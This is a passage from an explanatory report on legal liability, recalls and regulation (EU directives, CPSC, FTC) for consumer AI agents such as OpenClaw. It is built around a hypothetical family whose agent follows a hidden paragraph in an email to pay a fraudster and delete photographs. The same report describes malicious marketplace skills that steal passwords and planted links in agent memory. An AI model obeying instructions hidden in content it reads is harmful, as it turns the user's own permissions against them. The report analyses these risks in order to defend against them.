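If the Harlans lost their photographs through a skill, whoever wrote it would be most at fault. A thief who planted it is liable for fraud but hard to find. An honest amateur who left a flaw in a free skill is in the same position as the jam seller. A defendant in Europe could also argue that a skill is information and not software, since many skills consist mostly of written instructions for the model, with little or no program code. A court should probably reject this argument, because the agent carries out the text much as a computer carries out code.

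The marketplace ClawHub might be liable as a seller, but American courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are sellers. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded, although another company had supplied it, because Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment. The following year, the Supreme Court of Texas refused to treat Amazon as a seller in a similar case. ClawHub, a directory of free files, does much less than Amazon did. It could also rely on Section 230, which protects sites that host other people's uploads more clearly than it protects the makers of agents.

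The Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a free code library on a public package repository, and concludes that neither the library's developer nor the repository has obligations under the Act. ClawHub looks like such a repository. OpenClaw reports that the Chinese technology company Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to ClawHub and to the project's security. Their work doesn't make Tencent a manufacturer, because the guidance exempts people who contribute without controlling releases.

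A company that sells an agent with ClawHub connected to it is more exposed. Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer controls a third party's component if it authorises the component's supply or presents it as part of its own product. Merely making the connection technically possible or recommending certain brands doesn't count as control. So the company is probably safe if it only lets users add skills, but not if it marks skills as "approved" inside its own app or installs them by default.

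### Forks and products built on OpenClaw

The MIT licence lets anyone make a fork, a separate copy that its new owner develops independently. If someone substantially changes a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially, the Directive treats that person as the manufacturer. The Act has a parallel rule. Addleshaw Goddard says that under the final guidance, a person who alters part of a product is responsible only for that part if the rest stays as secure as before, while someone who assembles components into a new product under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. A hobbyist has no such liability for a fork. The foundation can't repair copies that others control.

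Large companies already build on OpenClaw. Microsoft's Scout, a line of always-on agents for businesses, uses OpenClaw's technology. If Scout damaged a worker's private files, Microsoft couldn't pass the claim on to OpenClaw's volunteers.

Nvidia's NemoClaw is a less clear case. One command installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's open models and a protected environment to run them in on the user's own hardware. Nvidia earns its money from chips, and a free agent that runs at home gives people a reason to buy one. An American court could therefore treat NemoClaw like the hair-product sample. The Commission's draft is more lenient. In one of its examples, a company that sells an operating system and publishes free code libraries for its users is only a steward.

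Suppose a manufacturer in Shenzhen sells a phone in Europe with a renamed copy of OpenClaw installed. The manufacturer is liable, but a family in Ghent may not want to sue in China. The Directive therefore also makes the European importer liable, along with any authorised representative the manufacturer has appointed in the Union. If there is neither, the warehouse company that handled the parcel is liable. The shop that sold the phone becomes liable if it doesn't name one of these companies or its own supplier within a month of the family asking. If the family downloads an agent directly from a Chinese website, there may be no importer or shop.

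In the United States, retailers are often strictly liable for defective products, although some states exempt them unless the injured person can't recover from the manufacturer. A suit against a foreign manufacturer can fail on jurisdiction before the court considers the defect. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's metal-cutting machine had seriously injured a worker's hand in New Jersey, and the Supreme Court held that he couldn't sue the company in that state's courts.

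### One agent, four ways of releasing it

The table compares four ways the same program, with the same flaw, could reach the Harlans' kitchen. It assumes that the agent counts as a product, that the photographs count as property, and that the family can prove a defect. It leaves out the fraudster, Nina's share of the fault, and the model's supplier, whom the family could try to sue in all four cases.

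| How the agent is released | Who is liable in the US | Who is liable under the EU Directive | Role under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's hobby repository | Probably nobody without proof of negligence; then the developer | Nobody; national fault law only | None |
| A sponsored foundation, free of charge | Unsettled for strict liability; the foundation if negligent, and perhaps a sponsor that employs the person in charge | Nobody; national fault law only | The foundation is a steward |
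| A paid service hosted by a company | The company | The company, including for free code it built in | The company is the manufacturer if users install its app; otherwise usually none |
| Preinstalled on a phone or laptop | The device maker, and in many states the shop | The device maker, plus the importer and any authorised representative if the maker is outside the EU | The device maker is the manufacturer; importers and shops have duties of their own |

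The family suffers the same loss in every row, but its chance of compensation changes sharply between the second row and the third, where somebody starts charging money.

### Should free agents be exempt?

During the negotiations over the Cyber Resilience Act, the Linux Foundation and other organisations warned that liability for developers could have a "chilling effect" (ITPro, *"Ill-informed" EU lawmakers risk blurring the definition of open source*). The prediction is plausible, though lawmakers relaxed the rules before anyone could test it. A volunteer has no revenue to pay a judgment, so a suit would ruin the volunteer and still leave most of the victims uncompensated. The reasoning in *Greenman* doesn't fit volunteers either, because they don't charge prices through which they could spread the cost of accidents, as a manufacturer can.

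Open code also has public benefits that a liability rule could reduce. Outsiders could count OpenClaw's exposed installations, examine its defaults and write their own patches partly because its code is public. If publishing code were legally riskier than keeping it secret, some of that scrutiny would disappear.

These arguments are much stronger for contributors than for the organisation that releases the program. OpenClaw reports 4.5 million new agents a week. That figure is promotional and must include many agents that people tried once and abandoned, but it is too large for a hobby project. The announcement celebrates users who had never written code. The foundation has staff, a finance officer and wealthy donors, so it could buy insurance. It also knows about the main dangers, since its own security guide describes them.

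A free project controls its official release, even though it can't control forks or what owners do with their settings. The foundation decides whether a new installation can delete a folder without asking, and can change that default for everyone who installs it next week. It seems right to require whoever controls the official release to take reasonable care over its default settings once they know that ordinary households use the software. Contributors, forks and owners' later choices could stay exempt.

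Tying the duty to control over releases also avoids punishing sponsors that lack that control. OpenAI's security tool and Tencent's security staff presumably make OpenClaw safer, and a rule that made every donor liable would give both companies a reason to leave the project. A donor that directs the releases would still have the duty, however it records the money in its accounts.

Another weakness of the present exemption is that companies can organise themselves around it. A company that sells a complete agent for $20 a month is liable for all of it in Europe. If the company instead charges the family $20 a month for the model and donates to a foundation that gives the agent away, the harness that deleted the photographs has no manufacturer. Nothing suggests that anyone set up OpenClaw for this purpose, but the founders of future agents could choose this structure to avoid liability.

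## Recalling or disabling an agent already in use

Compensating the Harlans would not protect the next family whose agent reads the same email. Product safety law protects that family through recalls, which use notice, repair, replacement, refund or withdrawal to correct products already sold. A company can correct a hosted agent within hours, but some copies of a free agent cannot be reached.

### The American procedure

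The recall procedure of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress set out in section 15 of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), is the obvious model for recalling an agent. Lawyers disagree about whether the CPSC has any power over software.

Suppose customers tell a manufacturer that its new heater overheats. The manufacturer must "immediately inform" the CPSC once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the heater breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Under the agency's regulations, "immediately" means within 24 hours, after a short period for investigation. Distributors and retailers have the same duty unless they know that the CPSC already has adequate information.

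The CPSC then decides whether the defect amounts to a substantial product hazard. It doesn't have to compare the cost of a recall with the benefits. But it normally has to offer a formal hearing before ordering a recall, and consumer groups can take part as well as the company.

If the CPSC finds such a hazard, it can order the manufacturer to announce the defect on its website, notify online shops that list the heater, and write to every known buyer. The notice normally includes the model number, a photograph, any known injuries and the number of units, which nobody could supply for a free agent.

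The order can also require the manufacturer to repair the heater, replace it or refund the purchase price, less an allowance for use if the buyer has had it for a year or more. The manufacturer submits a plan, which the CPSC can change if it isn't working. In judging the plan, the CPSC must consider whether a repair "changes the intended functionality of the product". An update that stopped an agent from making payments would raise that question.

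Finally, the CPSC can prohibit further manufacture, import and sale. During the proceedings, it can ask a court to halt distribution temporarily. Selling a recalled product is illegal, and the CPSC notes that this applies to voluntary recalls agreed with the agency as well as ordered ones.

Most recalls happen without a hearing. A company can challenge an order in federal court, so the CPSC usually tries to negotiate first, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. The agency also offers a faster process, in which its staff make no preliminary finding of a defect if the company starts a recall within 20 working days.

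The CPSC has weaker tools when a company refuses to negotiate. Murray (2025), in *Safe At Home in 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG, counted 305 recalls in 2024 and another 63 cases in which the agency could only warn the public because the company would not cooperate. All but four of those 63 products were sold only online. In July 2026 the government asked a federal court to block imports and sales of a water heater that had allegedly caused hundreds of fires. Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters* describes the legal provision behind the request as rarely used.

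Tort law adds little pressure to recall a product. Under the 1998 Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a defective product only if the government ordered the recall. A seller that starts a voluntary recall must carry it out with reasonable care. The rule slightly favours companies that don't start one, although they may still have a duty to warn.

### How many recalled products get corrected

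CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% across 865 closed cases. That figure includes stock in factories, warehouses and shops, which companies can simply withdraw.

The rate is much lower when a company has to reach people at home. According to Registria (2018), CPSC data show that companies corrected only 6% of products when they announced a recall by press release alone, compared with 50% when they contacted buyers directly. Registria sells product registration services, so it benefits from the contrast. Other differences between companies may also explain part of the gap, since a company can contact buyers directly only if it knows who they are.

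Data on recalls are incomplete. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that only 61% of companies had filed more than three-quarters of their progress reports for recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020. It also criticised the CPSC for using the correction rate as its only measure of success.

A corrected product may still be dangerous. In November 2022 the company behind Black + Decker garment steamers recalled 518,500 of them because they sprayed hot water, and offered a replacement part. Murray reports that by April 2024 the company had received 317 more complaints, 94 of them about steamers that already had the repair or the new design. It then offered full refunds.

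### Amazon and other sellers' goods

In July 2021 the CPSC began a case against Amazon over carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. Other companies sold these goods through Amazon's website, and Amazon stored and shipped them. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), Amazon sold more than 418,000 of them between 2018 and 2021.

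Amazon argued that the Act protected it as a "third-party logistics provider", a business that solely receives, holds or transports goods without owning them. An administrative judge rejected the argument, and in July 2024 the CPSC unanimously held that Amazon was a distributor and therefore responsible for a recall.

Amazon had already refunded customers and told them to stop using the products. The CPSC objected that Amazon's messages left out the word "recall" and gave buyers too little incentive to return or destroy the goods. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), the agency's final order in January 2025 required Amazon to post the recalls on its website, email buyers and put a notice on each buyer's order page.

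Amazon sued the CPSC in March 2025, complaining that the agency had singled it out to extend its authority over online marketplaces instead of writing a general rule (Amazon, 2025). On 24 November 2026 a federal court in Maryland ruled for the CPSC and dismissed the suit. Amazon told Dow Jones Newswires that it was reviewing its options (Morningstar, *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders*, 2026), so it may still appeal.

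If the ruling stands and the Act covers software, the CPSC could argue that a skills marketplace is a distributor too. ClawHub scans and lists the files it hosts, so it does more than hold them. The argument is weaker than the one against Amazon because ClawHub doesn't take payment or handle goods.

The timetable would be far too slow for agents. More than five years passed between the CPSC's complaint and the court's ruling, and an AI company might replace its model a dozen times in that period.

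### Tesla's recall by software update

Cars have their own safety statute and agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has accepted software updates as recall remedies for years. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of every car it had built with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's investigation had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part.

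The remedy was an over-the-air update meant to keep drivers attentive and reduce confusion about which mode the car was in. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows how quickly the update spread.

| End of quarter | Cars updated, of 2,031,220 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this recall had worked, although it was excellent by the usual measure. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), 20 crashes in updated cars had raised concern. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why these weren't part of the recall.

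*NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that NHTSA tested Autopilot with the driver-facing camera covered and found no difference in how the warnings began before and after Tesla's recall update. The engineering professor Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024) that drivers rely too heavily on such systems and stop paying attention, and that no monitoring technology can make them pay attention. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion since.

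A similar doubt has arisen about Waymo's driverless taxis. CBT News reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into 2,895 vehicles over violations involving school buses, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo had finished installing a software fix.

These cases are useful precedents for agents. NHTSA and Tesla treated weak protection against foreseeable misuse as a safety defect, and the Harlans would describe an "always allow" button with no limits the same way. The recall reached nearly every car, but that didn't settle whether the cars were safer. A company that updates an agent should therefore have to test whether the new version fixes the original failure, and shouldn't let users switch the fix off with one click.

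Another NHTSA case is less encouraging for the family. In April 2026 the agency closed its investigation of a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla with a phone app. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes across nearly 2.6 million cars. None caused injuries, and most caused minor property damage. An agency that focuses on injuries might also close an investigation into deleted photographs.

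### European duties to report and update

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the duty to report attacks took effect on 11 September 2026, and it covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must follow a fixed timetable:

- within 24 hours, an early warning;
- within 72 hours, a fuller notification, including any corrective steps it has taken or users can take;
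- within 14 days of having a fix or workaround, a final report.

The reports go through one online platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is too slow, the response team can tell users instead.

The Harlans' email probably triggers this duty. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a fraudster exploited one in the family's agent without their permission. If the agent had deleted the photographs because it misunderstood Nina, no one would have exploited a vulnerability. A separate duty to report severe security incidents might apply, but only on a generous reading.

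From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer will have to provide free security updates and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where appropriate, the updates must install automatically by default, and the user must be able to opt out. A manufacturer that learns its product breaks the Act's requirements must correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and national authorities can order any of these.

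The Act also calls for manufacturers to separate security updates from new features where that is technically feasible. This is easy for a patch to the harness but hard for a new model, because one set of parameters determines both how well the agent resists hidden instructions and how well it books flights. Users who want the safer model have to accept all its other changes.

The preamble to the EU's Product Liability Directive says that the Directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates. But a manufacturer's liability for failing to supply a necessary update generally lasts ten years from the date the product went on the market, and a substantial modification starts a new period. The manufacturer isn't liable if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

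American federal law imposes no general duty to keep updating consumer software. European users of Dots or a similar agent may therefore get safety updates that the company isn't legally required to give its American customers, although a company running one worldwide service would probably fix it for everyone.

### Who can reach each part

An agent can't be recalled as a single item, because its parts are in different places and different people control them. The speeds below are estimates.

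| Part | Who can correct it | How fast | What the correction may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The AI company that runs it | Minutes to switch it off, weeks or months to retrain it | Tasks that worked only with the old version |
| Hosted harness | The company that runs it | Hours | Permissions the user granted elsewhere, such as at a bank |
| Skill | The marketplace can delist it, and the owner can uninstall it | Minutes to stop new downloads | Installed copies, and passwords already stolen |
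| Stored memory | The host if it is on the company's servers, otherwise the owner | Hours, or whenever the owner looks | Copies in backups or in other agents |
| Local copy of the harness | The publisher writes the update, and the owner's computer has to install it | Days to never | Owners who have turned updates off |
| Fork | Whoever maintains it, if anyone does | Unpredictable | Everything, if the maintainer has left |

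A recall can easily overlook the agent's memory. A new harness that loads the old memory could also load a planted link, like the one to a stranger's document in the tests by Shapira and colleagues. But wiping the memory would destroy the user's notes and preferences, and perhaps evidence for a lawsuit. The company should set suspicious entries aside and keep a copy.

A recall notice for a malicious skill has to tell owners what to do as well as announce the skill's removal. If the skill has stolen passwords, the owner needs to change them, ideally from another device. Delisting a skill prevents new installations but does not repair agents that already have it.

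The company that supplies the model may have the most effective control over free agents such as OpenClaw. OpenClaw's foundation can't contact the people who run old copies, but those copies usually send text to an AI company's servers every time they work. That company could refuse requests from versions with a known flaw, or train its model to resist a particular attack. This would be an imperfect recall, since a modified copy can misreport its version and some owners run a model on their own machine. It would also give a few AI companies considerable power over software they didn't write.

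Any channel that can update millions of agents is itself a target for attackers, as the tampered release of Cline showed. Publishers therefore need to sign their updates cryptographically, and a user's agent should never accept an update because of instructions in an email.

### The harm a shutdown can do

Disabling a product remotely can look worse than the original problem. In 2009, Amazon found that a publisher had sold Kindle editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* without the rights, so it deleted them from customers' devices and refunded the price. Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised publicly, and Amazon settled a lawsuit brought by a student whose notes on *1984* had become useless.

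A more serious case followed in 2016, when Samsung and the CPSC recalled about 1.9 million Galaxy Note7 phones in the United States because their batteries could catch fire. By December customers had returned more than 93% of them, and Samsung prepared an update to stop the rest from charging. The network operator Verizon at first refused to distribute the update because some customers had no other phone and might need to call for help over the holidays, but sent it in January.

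Verizon had a point, even though the phones were dangerous. Suppose Nina's aunt Ruth has poor eyesight and relies on her own agent to read her post, pay the electricity bill and reorder her heart medicine. If the company switches off every agent at noon on a Friday, it protects thousands of people from a fraudster but leaves Ruth without her medicine on Monday. A sudden stop can also interrupt a task halfway, such as after the agent has cancelled one flight but before it has booked another.

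When an agent already in use proves dangerous, the company that runs it should usually disable the dangerous powers and leave the rest. For example, an agent that may no longer pay anyone new can still safely read its user's mail. If the company must shut down the whole service, it should first finish or reverse open tasks, give each user a list of upcoming payments and appointments, and offer a person to call.

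A government can also force a company to withdraw an agent's underlying model for reasons unrelated to consumer safety. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export law doesn't require a finding of a defect, notice to consumers or a refund. An agent built on either model would have needed a different one for nearly three weeks, and a replacement may handle the same permissions less carefully. A company that runs agents for households should test a substitute model in advance.

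### A recall plan for the Harlans' agent

Suppose the company behind the $20 agent reads Nina's complaint on a Monday morning, searches its logs and finds that the same hidden paragraph has reached 31 other households. A sensible plan would have the following steps.

1. **Within the hour.** The company blocks payments to new payees and permanent deletions for every user. Agents go on reading mail and paying familiar bills. The company preserves the logs and asks the banks involved to stop any payments still in progress.
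2. **The same day.** It puts a notice in the app, headed "Product safety recall", which says that a stranger's email can make the agent spend money and delete files. The blocked powers stay off until the user responds. Users who don't open the app get a text message or a call.
3. **Within 24 hours.** If the agent is on sale in Europe, the company sends the early warning that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. In the United States it has no clear federal duty to report, but it could tell the CPSC anyway.
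4. **Within a week.** An update keeps deleted files for 30 days, holds payments to new payees until morning and cancels every unlimited "always allow". Users can't reverse these changes in the settings. The company also removes planted instructions from stored memory.
5. **After a month.** The company runs the original email, and variations on it, against the updated agent in a test environment. It publishes the share of users with the update and the share of attacks that still succeed.

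The heading matters because of the Amazon dispute, and because the EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires its wording on recall notices and discourages softening terms such as "voluntary". The fifth step comes from the Tesla case.

Under the American statute, even a perfect recall would get the Harlans only a refund of the purchase price, which is $20 or $40 for a few weeks of the service. It wouldn't replace the $1,800 or the photographs, so the family would still need a lawsuit or the card issuer's help.

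With the free agent, the Harlans would get no refund, and most of the plan would depend on them. The foundation could release the same update, ask ClawHub to remove the email skill if that was at fault, and post a warning. The model company could train its model to resist the hidden text or refuse requests from old versions of the agent. Nina would still have to install the update and check the agent's memory on her laptop. If the family were running an abandoned fork with a model on their own machine, no company could reach it, and they would have to uninstall it.

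## What consumer agencies can and cannot do about software

The company behind the Harlans' $20 agent might recall it voluntarily. If the company refused, the family would want a public agency to step in, but no single U.S. agency has all the powers they need. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order recalls but deals with bodily injury, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act over stolen money but has no recall procedure.

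### Whether a program is an "article"

The 1972 Act gives the CPSC power over consumer products, defined as any "article, or component part thereof" that a business makes or distributes for sale to consumers, or for their personal use or enjoyment, in and around homes, schools and similar places. The definition doesn't depend on a price, so an agent isn't excluded just because it is free. But "article" ordinarily means a physical thing, so software may not qualify.

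No court appears to have decided whether software is an article under the Consumer Product Safety Act. The nearest precedent comes from trade law. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a company in Pakistan sent digital models of teeth over the internet to Texas, where an affiliate used them to make dental aligners. A federal appeals court held that "articles" in the Tariff Act meant material things, so the trade commission couldn't block the files. The Tariff Act has a different purpose, but any agent company fighting the CPSC would cite the case.

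The words "component part" help the CPSC more, at least when the software is inside a device. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let owners silence an alarm by waving a hand could also delay a real warning. The remedy was a software update that switched the feature off. The agency's staff took the same approach in the CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), writing that no statute told the agency to regulate AI as such, but that consumer products with built-in AI were within its authority.

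On that view, an agent that a manufacturer installs on a phone before sale is part of an article, but the same agent downloaded onto Nina Harlan's laptop may be outside the CPSC's authority. This is a strange distinction, since the two copies behave identically.

### Whether anyone could get hurt

The larger obstacle is the Act's other key phrase, "unreasonable risk of injury", which covers only bodily harm and illness. When the CPSC announced a public hearing on internet-connected products in March 2018, it excluded data security and privacy. Its staff repeated this position in the *Status Report on the Internet of Things (IoT) and Consumer Product Safety* (2019), saying that the agency did not treat these issues as hazards it would address "absent an associated unreasonable risk of injury".

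Those words don't cover the Harlans' losses. The CPSC says in its press releases that product accidents cost more than $1 trillion a year, including property damage, but property damage isn't an injury under the Act.

The 2019 staff paper is more useful for agents that control physical things. It uses the word "hazardization" for cases where a product that was safe when sold becomes dangerous through its network connection. It lists four causes: malicious hacking, defective third-party software, defective updates from the manufacturer, and changes made by the consumer. A personal agent could be the source of any of them. In one example, a badly designed third-party app makes a robotic vacuum cleaner lose its way and fall downstairs onto a small child. In another, a hacked heating system shuts down in an elderly person's home on a very cold day.

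Suppose the Harlans also let their agent control a space heater, and the hidden paragraph tells it to run the heater all night. The CPSC staff listed space heaters among the products that could be dangerous if turned on remotely, so the agency would have a plausible case against the heater's manufacturer for letting the heater start with no one in the room. The manufacturer would blame the agent. Again, the CPSC could pursue the agent's maker too only if the agent counts as an "article".

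The staff also foresaw that a manufacturer able to fix a defect over the internet might do so without telling the public, its customers or the agency. Companies routinely change hosted agents this way, and one that silently blocked the Harlans' email attack would leave 32 families unaware that they should check their bank statements.

Both papers are staff opinions that the commissioners never adopted, and they predate agents like OpenClaw. A later CPSC could read the Act more broadly, but it would probably have to defend that reading in court. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute.

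### Staff, money and commissioners

The CPSC is small. Congress gave it about $151 million for 2024, when it had a little over 500 staff to cover thousands of kinds of products, from cribs to chainsaws. The Trump administration's budget proposal in 2025 would have abolished the agency and moved its work to the Department of Health and Human Services. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* describes more than a year of cuts and reports that former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever.

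The agency also has little experience with AI, and its staff called its abilities in this area "nascent". By 2021 it had hired a chief technologist with a background in AI, set up a working group and held a forum with more than 200 participants. The first step in its planned programme was to find a way to tell whether a product contains AI, and students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute developed the method.

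The CPSC normally has five commissioners. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democrats. A Republican left that summer, and Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, was then the only member for about a year. The agency needs a quorum to vote on new safety rules, and it regained one on 8 September 2026, when Brien Lorenze took office three weeks after Karen Sessions. In the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), Feldman praised "unprecedented enforcement results", which is hard to reconcile with the former staff's account. An agency with fewer people can still announce many recalls by concentrating on simple cases, but a case involving an autonomous agent would not be simple.

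The three dismissed commissioners sued and at first won back their jobs, but they lost after the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president could dismiss members of the FTC at will. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to the CPSC in September, and the trial judge closed the case on 30 November (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026).

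Congress gave members of both agencies fixed terms so that they could resist political pressure. A president can now replace the members who brought an action against an AI company, but can also get such an action faster, so the change doesn't always favour industry. It also makes the agencies' AI policy less predictable from year to year.

### The FTC's test for unfairness

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

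1. it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
2. consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
3. benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

FTC law suits the Harlans' case much better than product law does, because the FTC needn't show that the agent is a product and lost money is the most common injury it handles. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. If the Harlans and the 31 other households the hidden paragraph reached each lost $1,800, the total is $57,600. The claim over the photographs is less certain, since the FTC has traditionally given little weight to emotional harm, but it could argue that destroying someone's files is a concrete loss.

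The company would argue that a fraudster caused the injury. Two appeals courts have rejected similar arguments. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let customers create cheques on any bank account without proving they owned it, and fraudsters used it on a large scale. The court held the company responsible because it had created and delivered the cheques. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers broke into a hotel group's computers and stole guests' card details. The court said that a company could be responsible for harm it should have foreseen, even if criminals caused it. A harness that pays strangers on a stranger's instruction looks quite similar to the cheque website.

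Nina's "always allow" matters for the second condition, and the closest precedents concern children. In 2014 the FTC charged Apple with billing parents for their children's purchases inside games. After a parent typed a password for one purchase, a child could keep buying for 15 minutes without another prompt, and Apple hadn't told parents this. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to obtain informed consent. Amazon fought a similar case and lost in 2016. It argued that parents could have used its controls or asked for refunds, but the judge found that they couldn't reasonably avoid charges they didn't know were possible.

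Apple's 15-minute window was a milder version of an "always allow" button that never expires. If Nina's screen had clearly stated that the agent could pay anyone any amount, its maker would have a better defense than Apple did. On the third condition, the maker would cite the convenience of an agent that doesn't keep asking for permission. The FTC would compare that convenience with the burden of a small safeguard, such as holding payments to new payees until morning.

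### Orders that worked like recalls

The FTC can't order a recall under the Consumer Product Safety Act, but its settlements over insecure devices have had much the same effect.

- HTC, a phone maker, had changed the Android operating system in ways that let malicious apps send texts and record audio without the user's permission. In 2013 it agreed to release patches for millions of phones and to accept independent security reviews for 20 years.
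- TRENDnet sold home security cameras that it described as secure, and a hacker posted links to live pictures from nearly 700 of them. Under a settlement that became final in 2014, it had to tell customers about the flaw and the update that fixed it, and give them free help for two years.
- Oracle updated its Java software on people's computers but often left older, unsafe versions in place. Its 2015 settlement required it to tell users about the old versions and how to remove them.

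The HTC flaw is the closest to prompt injection, because in both cases something without authority uses the permissions of something that has it. The Oracle settlement is a better model for a locally installed agent, because the Harlans could install a repaired version of a free agent and still have the old one running on a schedule.

These orders apply only to the companies that signed them, and no judge tested the theory behind them. The FTC also ordered LabMD, a small medical laboratory that had let patient records leak through file-sharing software, to adopt a reasonable security program. LabMD challenged the order, and in 2018 a federal appeals court threw it out because it didn't tell the company what to stop doing. Orders about agents should be able to meet that standard, since they can include specific rules such as "make no payment to a new payee without a fresh confirmation."

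The FTC's limited power to recover money for consumers is a more serious problem. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC could not use its usual route to federal court to win refunds. A slower route remains, but the FTC must first complete its own proceedings and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Mere carelessness about hidden text would probably not meet that standard.

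The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation, but they are mainly for breaking an existing order or a specific rule. The maker of the Harlans' agent could therefore expect an order to improve its practices but no fine. Meta, however, paid $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order, and the order that followed requires it to review the privacy risks of new products before launch. If it skipped that review for Muse, it could face fines immediately.

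Individuals can't sue under the FTC's statute, although many states have similar laws that let them. The FTC also has no authority over genuine charities, because Congress limited it to businesses that operate for their own or their members' profit. It therefore probably has no authority over OpenClaw's foundation, though it does over OpenAI, which is a company.

### Rytr and the chairman's change of emphasis

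The FTC's attitude to AI tools has changed considerably in two years. Andrew Ferguson, then a minority commissioner, dissented from the 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP, he argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers can't avoid, and that penalising a general-purpose tool because customers might use it to deceive people would discourage innovation. In 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC withdrew the order.

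His argument would protect the agent's maker if Nina's nephew Dean used it to send false invoices. It does much less for the maker in the Harlans' own case, where nobody is complaining that a customer misused the tool and the customers themselves have already lost the money.

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson dismissed the idea that companies could blame their agents. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?" He also suggested that developers should be liable for the harm if their instructions in a security test lead to hacking, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

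The analogy works well for a laboratory that launches its own agents. It works less well in a home, where at least two people gave the agent instructions. Nina told it to deal with the inbox, and the fraudster told it to pay. If an agent is a tool, a company could argue that the owner is responsible for how it is used. Product law can answer that argument, because a saw can be badly designed however the carpenter holds it, but Ferguson's remark doesn't include that point.

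Ferguson also said that audit trails show what really happened. Zweifel-Keegan reads this as, in effect, a federal standard requiring companies to keep detailed logs of who authorised each task and with what limits. That seems too strong, because a conference remark is not binding, but a company without such logs would be in a poor position if the FTC investigated.

### The investigation of AI companies

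The FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR earlier in the year, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR is a research group that evaluates AI models and had examined security incidents for the two companies. A spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

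On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describes demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later and to compel senior executives to testify. The agency doesn't appear to have filed a complaint since.

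The incidents behind the investigation involved test agents, but the requests for marketing and privacy documents could extend it to consumer products, since deception is the FTC's most reliable legal theory. A company that calls its agent secure while knowing that hidden text can make it pay strangers faces legal risk under the law as already interpreted.

### The case against a bolder FTC

Many people who support consumer protection don't want the FTC to regulate AI more, and the agency's history supports their view. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. *The Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers. In response, the FTC adopted the three-part unfairness test in 1980 to reassure Congress that it wouldn't ban things simply because it disliked them. Congress wrote the test into the statute in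 1994.

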